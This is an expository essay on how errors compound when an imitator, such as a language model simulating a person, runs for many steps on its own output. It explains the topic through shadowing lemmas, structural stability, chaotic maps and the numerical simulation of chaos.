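# When an Approximate Imitation of Human Thinking Stays Faithful over Long Runs

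## What it means for an imitator to stay faithful

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, one system learns from recordings to reproduce what another system does. The recordings may come from a physical simulation, a skilled driver or a person writing letters. The system that learns is the *imitator*, and the system it reproduces is the *original*. The imitator is usually trained on a single step, learning what comes next given the situation so far. Many uses, including proposals to hand long pieces of work to imitated people, need far more than one step, so the imitator has to continue from its own earlier output.

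Suppose engineers train a model on years of one person's letters, notes and choices, until it predicts the person's next sentence or decision about as well as a close colleague could. They then let it run alone for thirty days, making one decision every ten minutes for sixteen hours a day, or 2,880 decisions in all. On day thirty, the model writes a letter about a plan it made on day twelve. We cannot tell from its accuracy on single predictions whether the person might have written that letter.

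Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *E2Sim*, used language models to simulate people's working and private lives over 60 days. They describe a failure that single-step tests miss, in which a run can "remain locally plausible while gradually becoming repetitive." Their scores measure whether a simulated life is coherent, so they cannot show how far it would depart from a particular real one.

### States, rules and rollouts

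A *state* is everything about a system at one moment that affects what it does next. The *rule* turns the present state into the next one, and an *orbit* is the sequence of states that follows from a given start. For a pendulum, the state is two numbers, the angle and the speed. For a language model, it is the text in the context window, which is all the text the model can take in at once. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) show in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that any language model with a finite window is a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends, with fixed probabilities, only on the present state. The number of states is finite but enormous. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the researchers count about 10^9632 possible transitions, but the training text had only about 5 × 10^11 word pieces, so a long run is bound to pass through states that the training never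 covered.

In research on driving and robots, the *expert* is the original being imitated, and a *policy* is a rule that picks actions from observations. *Behaviour cloning* uses ordinary supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's recorded actions.

The *one-step error* is the distance between the imitator's next step and the original's when both start from the same state. In a *rollout*, each of the imitator's outputs becomes its next input. The number of steps in a rollout is the *horizon*, H.

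The *Lyapunov exponent* is the average exponential rate at which a small gap between two runs of the same rule grows, or shrinks if the exponent is negative. A system with several dimensions has several exponents. The Lorenz system, a three-variable model of moving air and the standard example of chaos, has exponents of about 0.9, 0 and −14.5, according to *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy, 2024). In each unit of time, a small gap in one direction grows on average to about 2.5 times its size, while a gap in another direction shrinks almost to zero.

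### Four standards of fidelity

The strictest standard, *path fidelity*, requires a rollout to go through the same sequence of states as the original from the same start. A looser standard requires only a *possible path*, one that stays close to some sequence the person could have taken, perhaps from a slightly different start. Mathematicians call the precise version of this shadowing. *Statistical fidelity* requires long-run frequencies and averages to match, regardless of the sequence. Or the user may want only *the same results* from the work, such as answered letters or a sound budget.

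Suppose a clerk receives twenty letters every morning, tosses a coin to decide whether to start with the oldest or the newest, and answers them all by evening. An imitator that has learned this perfectly still makes its own tosses. The chance that they all match the clerk's over thirty days is one in 2^30, or about one in a billion, so the imitator almost certainly fails path fidelity. The clerk would almost certainly fail it too if the month were repeated with fresh tosses. Yet each day the imitator follows an order the clerk could have chosen, it uses each order about half the time, and it answers every letter.

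There are other ways to meet one standard and fail another. Shuffling the hours in the clerk's diary keeps the share of time spent on each activity exact, but produces a month nobody could live. An imitator whose coin happens to land "oldest first" thirty times in a row follows a possible path, but its frequencies are badly wrong.

Climate modellers already work with statistical fidelity. *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems* (2025) reports century-long rollouts (146,095 six-hourly steps) by learned emulators of a climate simulation. The test compares the distributions of climate variables with those of the original simulation over the same period, and doesn't require the emulators to match the weather on any particular day. All the generative models stayed stable.

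Short-range accuracy does not guarantee accurate long-run statistics. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that AI weather models beat numerical solvers at ranges of up to 15 days, but that realistic runs over longer periods remain a fundamental challenge. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) reports that a correction requiring no retraining has since kept one of these models close to the observation-based record of the seasons in five ten-year runs, but it includes no uncorrected versions of those runs for comparison.

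A standard for imitating people must also specify whose statistics the imitator should match. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* that a simulator can match a group's totals while making its members too similar. This is a failure if the simulator is meant to stand in for one particular person.

Under the same-results standard, the length of the run matters. According to *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026), learned emulators eventually diverge on hard enough problems, however well they are trained, and the practical question is how long the emulator needs to stay accurate. A user who wants one week of letters, for example, may not need the imitator to be accurate in week four.

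### How one-step errors add up

The simplest rule that shows the growth of errors has a single number as its state and multiplies it by a positive constant: x → ax. Its Lyapunov exponent is the natural logarithm of a. Let the imitator follow the same rule with an error of at most ε at every step, and start both systems from the same number. After one step they differ by at most ε. The second step multiplies that gap by a and adds a fresh error, which makes at most aε + ε. After H steps the gap is at most

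ε(1 + a + a² + … + a^(H−1)).

If a is below 1, this sum stays under ε/(1 − a) no matter how long the run is. If a equals 1, the sum is εH. If a is above 1, it is ε(a^H − 1)/(a − 1), which grows exponentially with H. With ε = 0.001, the bounds are as follows.

| a | Lyapunov exponent | Bound on the gap | After 100 steps | After the month's 2,880 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.105 | ε/(1 − a) | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |
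| 1 | 0 | εH | 0.1 | 2.88 |
| 1.1 | 0.095 | ε(a^H − 1)/(a − 1) | about 138 | over 10^117 |

The one-step error is the same in every row, but the rule shrinks or amplifies earlier errors depending on a. At a = 0.9, the last ten errors make up about 65 per cent of the hundred-step bound, because the earlier ones have mostly shrunk away. At a = 1.1, the first ten make up about 61 per cent, because they have had the most steps to grow.

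How far better training extends the safe horizon therefore depends heavily on a. Suppose the user can tolerate a gap of 0.1. At a = 1, cutting ε to a tenth extends the safe horizon from 100 steps to 1,000. At a = 1.1, the same improvement extends it from 25 steps to 48.

These are worst cases, in which every error pushes the same way. If each error is +ε or −ε at random, the typical gap after 100 steps is only about 0.01 at a = 1, but still about 30 at a = 1.1. Real systems also stay within limits. If no two states are more than ten units apart, the gap cannot reach 138, and it stops growing at roughly the size of the range. By then the rollout carries no information about where the original is, though its statistics may still be right.

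Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of the sum for machine learning. Their version replaces *a* with a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. It also covers systems that involve chance, by comparing the two systems' probability distributions over states instead of single states. The bound is tight for deterministic linear rules.

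Their theorem assumes that the one-step error stays small in every state. Training doesn't ensure this, because it measures the error only in states the original visited. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe the consequence for robots in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. Small errors carry the robot into situations that are unlikely in the expert's demonstrations, where the policy has to act on unfamiliar observations and makes further errors. This is the usual account of *compounding error*, the growth of error over a rollout beyond the one-step error. *Heterogeneous Interaction Modeling With Reduced Accumulated Error for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction* (2024) avoids the assumption by deriving the same formula from errors along the original's path alone, but then the learned model must not magnify differences between states by more than a known factor, even where it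 has no data.

An imitator's total reward can stay close to the original's even after their paths diverge. Asadi and colleagues also bound the error in total reward when each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of state, the bound is γε/((1 − γ)(1 − γa)). For a = 1.1, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, this comes to 0.9, even over an endless run. At γ = 0.91, the product γa passes 1 and there is no bound. So a user who cares mainly about the near future may get a tolerable answer from a run that has long since left the original path, but a small increase in γ can remove the guarantee.

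### Why a person is harder than an equation

The rule x → ax is deterministic and never changes, and its whole state is visible. People differ from it in at least four ways.

One difficulty is the expert's memory. Zeng and colleagues call an expert Markovian if the next action depends only on the present observation, and they hold that human experts are "inevitably non-Markovian". They trained robot policies that saw only the last two observations, using demonstrations from experts with and without memory. When the experts had no memory, the policies tended to do best by taking a new observation before every action. When the experts had memory, it helped to carry out several planned actions without new observations in between. On a furniture-assembly task, the expert's memory affected this pattern much more than the interventions against compounding error did. Some of what looks like compounding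 error may therefore come from information missing from the state. The natural remedy is to include the past in the state, as a language model's context window does up to its length.

An imitator's answers can also differ from a person's by chance, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 US adults the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart, and people repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time. The best prompted simulation, which was given each person's interview and other survey answers, matched the first round 72.8 per cent of the time. Some of people's inconsistency is measurement error and some is real change of mind, but both make a perfect match too strict a standard for an imitator.

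The person's environment also changes over time. Colleagues reply, news arrives, and the person learns from both. Gong and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who reads papers and designs experiments for years, and whose choice of papers and expected results keep changing with what the student knows. For this reason, their simulation includes outside events and delayed consequences, and each simulated person reacts only to what has reached them. A model left alone for a month gets no news unless someone supplies it. It is then unclear whether to compare the model with the person after the month they actually lived, or after a hypothetical month spent equally cut off.

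The last difficulty is that recordings do not show a person's inner state. Cheng and colleagues filmed a shared office with 11 cameras for 43 hours and sorted what people did into six activities, one of them "use computer". A person finishing a grant application and a person drafting a resignation letter would both get that label. Their records would match today but differ tomorrow, and an imitator that predicted better from today's records still could not tell them apart.

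### Mathematics built for closed systems

Much of the theory of long runs began with smooth, fixed, deterministic rules, which have none of these features. Structural stability, in its classical form, means that small changes in such a rule leave the pattern of its orbits the same. Work on shadowing also began with such rules. Backes and Dragičević (2018), in *Shadowing for nonautonomous dynamics*, review the earlier shadowing theorems and note that all of them deal with rules that do not change over time. They then prove shadowing for a class of changing rules, under the strong assumption that small differences split throughout into some that shrink and some that grow at definite exponential rates, and that the nonlinear part of the rule is only a small disturbance.

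Mathematicians have also studied shadowing in systems that involve chance. *Stochastic Shadowing and Stochastic Stability* (2014) covers noise in well-behaved families such as uniformly hyperbolic attractors. *Topological Stability of Random cw-Expansive Systems with Shadowing* (Oliveira, Bilbao and Santana, 2026) covers systems in which a random draw picks the rule at each step. It defines shadowing by comparing the approximate run with a true run *under the same draws*. The clerk's imitator tosses its own coin, so the paper's theorem would not apply to it unless someone first matched its tosses to the clerk's.

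The error sum is easier to apply to human thinking than shadowing is, because it has a form that allows for chance. It still requires a complete state, a distance between states and a limit on how far one step can stretch that distance, and nobody has written down any of these for a person's thinking. Any argument from shadowing or the error sum, for or against an imitated person, is therefore an argument by analogy. Checking whether an imitator stays faithful requires measuring, over actual runs, whether small differences in what a person has just said or done tend to fade or grow, and whether the imitator's one-step error stays small in the situations that its own output creates.

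## Simple chaotic maps: where a run with small errors stays near a true run

Under a rule that stretches small gaps, accumulated errors soon carry an imitator's rollout far from the original's. The rollout may still stay close to a path the original could have taken from a slightly different start. Mathematicians have proved that this always holds for some chaotic rules, for runs of any length, if the one-step error is small enough. Two of those rules are simple enough to work through by hand.

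### The doubling map

The state is a number x from 0 up to 1, treated as a position on a circle of circumference 1, so 0.999 and 0.001 are 0.002 apart. The rule x → 2x mod 1 doubles the number and drops the whole part. Starting from 0.3, the orbit goes to 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and back to 0.6. Every small gap between two orbits doubles at each step, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose an imitator follows this rule but adds an error of ε = one millionth at each step, and both systems start at 0. The original stays at 0, because twice 0 is 0. The imitator moves to ε, 3ε, 7ε and, after n steps, (2^n − 1)ε. After 10 steps it is about 0.001 away. After 19 steps the accumulated error exceeds 0.5, the greatest possible distance between two points on this circle, and from about step 20 the imitator's position can't be used to predict the original's.

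If the original starts at ε instead of 0, it goes to 2ε, 4ε, 8ε and so on, and stays exactly one millionth ahead of the imitator forever.

A suitable start exists for any pattern of errors. Write the imitator's run as x_(n+1) = 2x_n + δ_n, where δ_n is the error at step n and lies between −ε and ε. We want a true orbit y_n = x_n + e_n, where e_n is a small correction. Since the true orbit obeys y_(n+1) = 2y_n, the corrections must obey

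e_(n+1) = 2e_n − δ_n.

Worked forwards, this equation doubles any mistake in the first correction. Worked backwards, it halves mistakes, because e_n = (e_(n+1) + δ_n)/2. Substituting for e_(n+1), then for e_(n+2), and so on gives

e_n = δ_n/2 + δ_(n+1)/4 + δ_(n+2)/8 + … = Σ δ_(n+k)/2^(k+1), with k running from 0.

The weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 1, so no correction is larger than ε, however long the run.

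For a run that ends, we can set the last correction to zero and work backward. The table shows this for four steps with errors of +1, −1, +1 and +1 millionths.

| Step | Error in the next move | Gap from the true orbit with the same start | Correction e_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.4375 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.125 |
| 2 | +1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | +1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | none | 7 | 0 |

The first correction depends on errors that the imitator has not yet made, so nobody can work out the right starting number in advance. Binary notation shows how one starting number can correct for all those later errors. Doubling shifts every binary digit of x one place to the left and drops the digit that passes the point. The digits far to the right in the starting number therefore determine where the orbit is much later, and changing them barely changes the starting number.

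Cutting ε to a tenth delays the run's separation from the true orbit with the same starting point by only three or four steps, but it also brings the nearby true orbit ten times closer for the whole run.

Rare errors do even less harm. If the imitator errs only once, at step 50, the correction is half the size of the error at step 50, a quarter of its size at step 49, and zero from step 51 onwards. Over a whole run, the sum of the corrections is never more than the sum of the errors. *Lipschitz sub-actions for locally maximal hyperbolic sets of a C¹ maps* (2021) proves a similar bound on summed distances in terms of summed errors for a much wider class of systems.

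### The cat map

The doubling map stretches every small gap, but most systems of interest stretch gaps in some directions and shrink them in others. The standard small example is Arnold's cat map. Its state is a pair of numbers (x, y), each on its own circle, and each step takes (x, y) → (2x + y, x + y), again keeping only the fractional parts. A step stretches a small gap along a line of slope 0.618 by a factor of (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618, and shrinks a gap at right angles to that line to (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382, of its size.

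If two runs start at the same point and one has an error of one millionth per step along the growing direction, they are 0.44 apart after 14 steps. After 15 steps the formula gives 1.15, which is more than the largest possible distance between two points in the space (about 0.71).

To find a true orbit near the run, split each error into a part along the growing direction and a part along the shrinking one, each at most ε. The growing direction works like the doubling map. Solving backwards divides by 2.618 at each step, and the correction is at most

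ε(1/2.618 + 1/2.618² + …) = ε/(2.618 − 1) ≈ 0.62ε.

Solving backwards along the shrinking direction would be a disaster, because dividing by 0.382 multiplies every mistake by 2.618. There we solve forwards, starting from a correction of zero, and the correction is at most

ε(1 + 0.382 + 0.382² + …) = ε/(1 − 0.382) ≈ 1.62ε.

The two directions are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the true orbit always stays within √3 ε, or about 1.73ε, of the run. The true orbit's starting point differs from the imitator's by at most 0.62ε, and only along the growing direction. At any later step, the correction along the growing direction depends on the errors still to come, and the correction along the shrinking direction depends on the errors already made.

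### The shadowing lemma

A sequence that follows a rule f with an error of less than α at every step is an α-*pseudo-orbit* of f. A true orbit *β-shadows* the sequence if the two stay within β of each other at every step. Coven, Kan and Yorke (1988), in *Pseudo-Orbit Shadowing in the Family of Tent Maps*, trace pseudo-orbits back at least to George Birkhoff, and the word "shadowing" to Rufus Bowen. Kato (1978), in *Stochastic Stability of Anosov Diffeomorphisms*, still called the shadowing property "stochastic stability", although its definition involves no probability.

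The general result covers rules whose growing and shrinking directions vary from point to point, as long as the same bounds on the rates hold everywhere. Let f be a *diffeomorphism*, a smooth rule with a smooth inverse, and let Λ be a compact set of states that f maps onto itself. For Λ to be hyperbolic, the directions of small change at each of its points must split into a shrinking family and a growing family, and f must carry each family to its counterpart at the next point. There must also be constants C and μ < 1, the same for all of Λ, such that n steps forwards multiply a shrinking displacement by at most Cμ^n, and n steps backwards do the same to a growing one.

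Meyer and Sell (1987), in *An Analytic Proof of the Shadowing Lemma*, give this statement:

*For every β > 0 there is an α > 0 such that each α-pseudo-orbit in Λ has a true orbit that β-shadows it. If β is small enough, each pseudo-orbit has only one such true orbit.*

The pseudo-orbit here has no first or last step. If it does have a first step, as a rollout does, the true orbit's starting point can vary somewhat along the shrinking directions, where differences soon fade.

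The Soviet mathematician Dmitri Anosov had a version of this result in the 1960s, in his work on free motion along negatively curved surfaces. He studied systems that are hyperbolic everywhere, now called Anosov systems. Yakov Sinai stated the result explicitly for Anosov diffeomorphisms in 1972, and Bowen proved it in 1975 for a larger class in which only the recurrent part of the motion has to be hyperbolic. In his lecture notes of the same year, Bowen wrote that the idea of a pseudo-orbit "has probably occurred to many people".

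The modern proof treats a whole run as a single point in a space of sequences. The distance between two sequences is the largest gap between them at any step. As before, we want corrections e_n that turn the pseudo-orbit x_n into a true orbit, which now means

e_(n+1) = A_n e_n + r_n(e_n) − δ_n.

Here A_n is the derivative of f at x_n, which says how f stretches very small displacements, and r_n is the remainder left over because f is not exactly linear. The doubling map and the cat map have no remainder, so we could solve for the corrections in one go. In general we have to guess:

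1. Take any sequence of small corrections and use it to compute the remainders r_n.
2. With the remainders held fixed, solve the linear equation that is left, backwards along the growing directions and forwards along the shrinking ones. The definite rates keep the solution small.
3. Use the result as the next guess.

Over tiny distances the remainder hardly changes when the guess does, so the procedure brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor. By the contraction mapping theorem, it therefore leaves exactly one guess unchanged, and that guess is the sequence of corrections we wanted.

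Meyer and Sell prove the same result using the inverse function theorem. *Shadowing and Hyperbolicity for Endomorphisms of Locally Compact Groups* (2026) applies the contraction argument to a class of maps that includes both the doubling map, which has no inverse, and the cat map. Bowen's proof is more geometric. He cuts the run into long blocks and, at each join, picks a point that shares its past with the orbit built so far and its future with the next block. After the last block, he runs the rule backwards to find the starting point, much as we did for four steps in the table above.

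For systems in continuous time, shadowing has to allow for differences in timing. Two points on the same orbit, one slightly ahead of the other, neither separate nor converge at an exponential rate, so the direction of motion is not hyperbolic. Koçak, Palmer and Coomes, in *Shadowing in Ordinary Differential Equations*, therefore let the true orbit take a slightly different time over each stretch. The true orbit passes close to the same places as the approximate one, in the same order, but over a long run it can get steadily further ahead or behind in time.

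### Rules without shadowing

Chaotic maps can have shadowing, and some non-chaotic maps lack it, such as the rotation of the circle, x → x + c. The rotation keeps the distance between any two orbits constant, so an imitator with an error ε of one millionth per step stays within 0.001 of the original for a thousand steps, far longer than with the doubling map. But if the error is always upwards, the imitator turns by c + ε at each step while every true orbit turns by c. The imitator then drifts by ε per step relative to any true orbit, wherever that orbit starts. After 500,000 steps it has shifted by half a circle, so no true orbit shadows the run forever.

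Stretching everywhere does not guarantee shadowing either if the rule also folds. Coven and colleagues studied tent maps, which send a number x between 0 and 1 to sx and a number x between 1 and 2 to s(2 − x), so the graph rises to a peak of height s and then falls. They proved that, for slopes s between √2 and 2, shadowing holds for almost every s but fails for an uncountable set of slopes that is dense in that range.

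Shadowing can fail at the peak, where an imitator that errs upwards lands above s, the highest value the rule can produce. Any true orbit is then below the imitator, and the gap grows by a factor of s at every step. Shadowing still holds if the peak's own orbit keeps returning very close to the peak on a suitable side, because the fold can then bring the two runs back together. With s = 2, the peak is already at the top of the permitted range, so the imitator cannot overshoot.

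When shadowing fails for a tent map, it fails for nearly all randomly chosen pseudo-orbits, however small the errors. Coven and colleagues also show that, if the errors are small enough, a true orbit of a tent map with a slightly larger slope stays close to the pseudo-orbit. An imitator's run may therefore be faithful to a slightly different original, even when the actual original could not have produced it.

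### Structural stability

While shadowing concerns one imperfect run under a fixed rule, structural stability concerns how all the runs change when the rule itself changes. Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin introduced the idea in 1937 for smooth motion in a disc, using the name *systèmes grossiers* ("rough systems"). *Structural stability* (Pugh and Peixoto, 2008) gives the original definition. A system is rough if adding any terms that are small enough, and have small enough first derivatives, to its equations leaves a system whose trajectories match the old ones after a continuous and reversible relabelling that moves each point only slightly.

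A frictionless pendulum is not structurally stable, because the slightest friction makes its otherwise endless swings die out. Andronov and Pontryagin announced that a system in the disc is structurally stable exactly when all its rest points and closed orbits are hyperbolic and no trajectory joins two saddle points, which are rest points that attract along one direction and repel along another. Proofs were not published until the 1950s. By then the mathematician Solomon Lefschetz had directed an English translation of a Soviet book on oscillations, which rendered "rough" as "structurally stable".

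In the 1960s Stephen Smale took the question to higher dimensions. For a diffeomorphism f, structural stability means that every rule g close enough to f, in its values and its first derivatives, has a continuous and reversible relabelling h of the states with

h(f(x)) = g(h(x)).

Relabelling a state and then applying g gives the same result as applying f and then relabelling. Each orbit of f therefore corresponds to one orbit of g, and both rules have the same number of periodic orbits of each length. Smale explains in *Differentiable Dynamical Systems* (1967) why the definition requires only that the relabelling h be continuous. A smooth relabelling would also have to preserve the exact growth rates at each fixed point, and almost any change to the rule alters them.

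Smale's survey lists maps of the cat-map type, on tori of any dimension, among the structurally stable systems, so a chaotic system can be structurally stable. Structural stability can also be defined for maps without an inverse, as Pugh and Peixoto point out, and it holds for the doubling map.

Smale and Jacob Palis conjectured in 1970 that a diffeomorphism is structurally stable exactly when it meets the two conditions below. Joel Robbin proved in 1971 that the conditions are sufficient for twice-differentiable diffeomorphisms. Clark Robinson extended this in 1976 to diffeomorphisms with one continuous derivative, and Ricardo Mañé proved in 1988 that the conditions are also necessary.

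- *Axiom A*: the set of non-wandering states is hyperbolic, and periodic orbits come arbitrarily close to every state in it. A state is non-wandering if every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains some orbit that leaves and comes back.
- *Strong transversality*: take the states whose future approaches one non-wandering orbit, and the states whose past approaches another. Wherever these two sets meet, they cross cleanly and are never merely tangent.

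Smale showed in 1966 that some systems cannot be approximated by any structurally stable one, although mathematicians had hoped for a time that nearly every system would pass such a test. According to the entry *Rough system* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, most chaotic systems that arise in applications, including the Lorenz system, are not structurally stable.

### Small errors and nearby rules

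Meyer and Sell show how shadowing leads to structural stability in a system that is hyperbolic everywhere. If g is within α of f, every orbit of f is an α-pseudo-orbit of g. If the derivatives are also close, g has growing and shrinking directions like those of f, so the shadowing lemma applies to g and exactly one orbit of g shadows each orbit of f. Let h(x) be the starting point of the orbit of g that shadows the orbit of f from x. One orbit of g can't shadow two different orbits of f, because any two orbits of f are at some time at least a fixed distance apart. So h is the relabelling that structural stability requires.

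The condition on derivatives matters. Here are two imitators of the doubling map:

- g₁(x) = 2x − 0.000001 sin(2πx)
- g₂(x) = 2x − 0.000001 sin(2π · 300,000x)

Both g₁ and g₂ have a one-step error of at most one millionth at every point, so by that measure alone they are about equally accurate. The slope of g₁ stays between 1.99999 and 2.00001, and its orbits correspond one to one with those of the doubling map. The correction in g₂ oscillates 300,000 times around the circle, which makes its slope at 0 only about 0.12. Near 0, g₂ therefore shrinks the gap between two points more than eightfold, while the doubling map doubles it. A run of g₂ that comes within 0.9 millionths of 0 stays near 0 from then on, whereas the doubling map has no such attracting point.

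Shadowing still holds for g₂. The true orbit of the doubling map that stays at 0 forever is within one millionth of any run that starts inside the trap. But all these runs share that one shadow, so the orbits of the two rules no longer match one to one. The shadow is also a very unusual orbit for the doubling map, which is a problem in computer simulations of chaos too.

The two ideas also differ in how closely the shadow follows the run. For the cat map, the shadow stays within 1.73 times the one-step error, whatever the size of the error. A map has Lipschitz shadowing when one such multiple works for all small errors. *Lipschitz shadowing implies structural stability* (Pilyugin and Tikhomirov, 2010) proves that a diffeomorphism of a closed space has this property exactly when it is structurally stable. *Lipschitz Shadowing for Flows* (2011) proves the same for continuous time.

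Ordinary shadowing is weaker. The rule x → x − x³, for x between −½ and ½, draws every state towards 0, but ever more slowly. A constant upward error of one millionth holds a run at 0.01, where x³ equals the error. Every true orbit approaches 0, so its distance from this run approaches 0.01, which is ten thousand times the one-step error. This limiting distance shrinks to zero as the error does, so the rule has shadowing, but making the distance ten times smaller takes an error a thousand times smaller. The rule is not structurally stable, because adding the tiny term 0.0001x makes 0 repel nearby states and creates two new resting points, at 0.01 and −0.01.

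### What an imitator can inherit

Tikhomirov notes in *Quantitative aspects of the shadowing property* that pseudo-orbits arise from noise, rounding and incomplete knowledge of the law a system follows. An imitator is an example of incomplete knowledge. A deterministic imitator follows a rule close to the original's, so each of its rollouts is a pseudo-orbit of the original. Shadowing does not require the errors to follow a pattern, but they must be small in every state the rollout reaches, and the rollout must stay where the original is hyperbolic.

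Under those conditions, the run closely resembles one that the original could have produced from a slightly different start. The lemma does not guarantee that the original would have done the same from its actual start.

Suppose we use the doubling map to make decisions, accepting a request at each step if x is below 0.5 and refusing it otherwise. The decisions are then the binary digits of the starting number, with 0 for accept and 1 for refuse. Shifting the start by one millionth usually leaves the first 19 or so decisions unchanged. After that, any sequence of decisions, even accepting every request forever, can come from some start within a millionth of the real one. So knowing that the imitator's run is a possible path does not restrict its decisions from about the twentieth onward.

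Other hyperbolic systems are more restrictive. Bowen used shadowing to divide the recurrent part of such a system into finitely many regions, with a list of the moves allowed between them. Every sequence of regions that obeys the list belongs to some true orbit, so a run made entirely of allowed moves is possible as a whole, though not necessarily likely. This holds only if the state is complete. If the state leaves out a promise that a person made last week, a series of individually reasonable decisions may add up to something the person could never have done.

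If the imitator's derivatives are also close to the original's, structural stability implies that a continuous relabelling of states matches the orbits of the two rules. The imitator then has no traps or cycles that the original lacks, though it may reach some kinds of state more or less often than the original does. The condition on derivatives is a practical difficulty for neural networks that learn chaotic systems, because ordinary training scores their outputs but not the derivatives of those outputs.

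If a system only contracts, its imitator has path fidelity. With no growing direction, every correction can be solved forwards from zero, so the shadow can have the same start as the imitator. For a below 1, the error sum is at most ε/(1 − a), and this bound limits how far the imitator strays from what this original does from this start. A mistake about the starting state also fades away. The same bound holds if outside events push the state around at every step, as long as the original and the imitator receive the same pushes. Without such pushes, the system settles to a single resting state, so imitating it for long would be easy but of little use.

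## Computer simulations of chaos: when the nearby true run ends or misleads

A computer that simulates a chaotic rule is an imitator. It stores each number to a fixed length, about 16 decimal digits in ordinary double precision, so it rounds the result of nearly every step, and each rounding is a one-step error. Scientists have relied on such runs for decades, which makes computer arithmetic the first large test of approximate imitation. The test is also unusually clean because we know the original's rule exactly.

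Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi (1987), in *Do numerical orbits of chaotic dynamical processes represent true orbits?*, explain why long simulations of chaos may be unreliable. If errors double at every step, as on the doubling map, a run with 50 binary digits loses the true orbit from the same starting point after about 50 steps, yet numerical studies often use hundreds of thousands of steps. The shadowing lemma would justify such long runs if the systems were hyperbolic, but the chaotic systems people usually study are not.

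### Ten million steps near a true orbit

The main example is the logistic map, x → 3.8x(1 − x), started at 0.4. Using a Cray X-MP supercomputer, Hammel and colleagues proved that some true orbit stays within 10^−8 of the computed run for 10 million steps. They obtained similar results for the Hénon map, a standard chaotic rule with two variables. The conference proceedings *EQUADIFF 7* contain a similar proof for a 426,000-step run in single precision, which keeps about seven decimal digits. A true orbit stays within 10^−5 of that run, so the run loses only two digits.

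These results are easy to misread. Silva, Milani and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Hammel et al. (1987)*, reported that the theorem fails on a modern computer, but their test measured path fidelity rather than shadowing, because all of their runs started at exactly 0.4. They ran the logistic map with the multiplications in two different orders, and again with 1,000-digit arithmetic. By step 51 the two ordinary runs were more than 10^−8 apart, a loss of path fidelity that everyone expects.

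Hammel and colleagues also conjectured that if the one-step error is δ, a true orbit will typically shadow the run to within √δ for about 1/√δ steps. For δ = 10^−16, that means a distance of 10^−8 over about 100 million steps.

The square roots come from the fold at the top of the map, whose graph is a parabola with its peak at x = ½. We find the shadow by working backwards, as with the doubling map. Suppose the run is at a distance u from ½, so its next value lies 3.8u² below the peak, and the true orbit's next value has to be higher than the run's by d. If d is more than 3.8u², the true orbit would need a value above the peak, which is impossible. Since d is about as large as δ, this can happen when the run comes within roughly √δ of ½. A chaotic run comes that close about once every 1/√δ steps.

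### When a shrinking direction starts to grow

With two or more variables, a fold can make the growing and shrinking directions line up, so we can no longer split an error cleanly between them. *Unstable dimension variability and synchronization of chaotic systems* classes this as a moderate difficulty, because shadows still last a long time. The difficulty is severe when the number of growing directions changes from place to place. Mathematicians call this *unstable dimension variability*, and Ralph Abraham and Stephen Smale gave the first example.

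On the cat map, future errors determine the correction along the growing direction, and past errors determine it along the shrinking one. Suppose instead that gaps along one direction halve at every step for 50 steps, then double at every step for 50 more. At the switch, past and future errors require different corrections along that same direction. If the two corrections differ by ε, the best compromise is to split the difference, which leaves a mismatch of ε/2. This mismatch doubles with each step away from the switch, both forward and backward, and reaches 2^49 ε at each end of the run. With ε = 10^−16, the nearest true orbit is about 0.06 away at each end.

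A *finite-time Lyapunov exponent* is the average growth rate over a stretch of a run, such as 50 steps. In 1994, Dawson, Grebogi, Sauer and Yorke traced missing shadows to finite-time exponents that fluctuate around zero. In *Validity of numerical trajectories in the synchronization transition of complex systems*, Viana, Grebogi and colleagues show the effect in a ring of 21 logistic maps that influence each other at every step. A parameter α sets how quickly this influence falls with distance.

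When α is below about 0.94, the maps all settle into the same chaotic motion, and gaps between them shrink over every 50-step stretch. When α is about 1.146, growth and shrinkage balance on average, and shadows can be very short. When α is 2.5, the maps diverge from one another, nearly all the finite-time exponents are positive, and shadowing improves again. Shadowing is therefore worst where a direction does not consistently grow or shrink, and strong chaos is not the main obstacle here.

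The Fields Institute's *Robust route to unshadowability in physical systems* argues that this should happen in many systems made of coupled parts, without requiring any special symmetry or exact condition. *Heterogeneity of the Attractor of the Lorenz '96 Model* (2023) gives an example from a simplified model of the atmosphere. A chaotic run follows one unstable periodic orbit for a while and then moves to another, and at one such change the number of growing directions falls from five to four.

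### How long a shadow lasts

In 1997 Sauer, Grebogi and Yorke worked out how the distance and lifetime of a shadow depend on quantities one can compute in practice. Viana and colleagues relate the lifetime to the spread of the finite-time exponents. To see why the spread matters, suppose a coin toss decides at each step whether gaps in one direction double or halve. If the halvings get 47 ahead of the doublings over some stretch, and enough growth follows, the shadow has to be about 2^47 times the one-step error away from the computed run, which is 0.014 for errors of 10^−16. The table gives the average wait until the halvings first get that far ahead.

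| Share of steps that double gaps | Lyapunov exponent | Average wait in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.35 | 8 × 10^22 |
| 60% | 0.14 | 3 billion |
| 55% | 0.07 | 690,000 |
| 51% | 0.014 | 4,700 |
| 50% | 0 | 2,300 |

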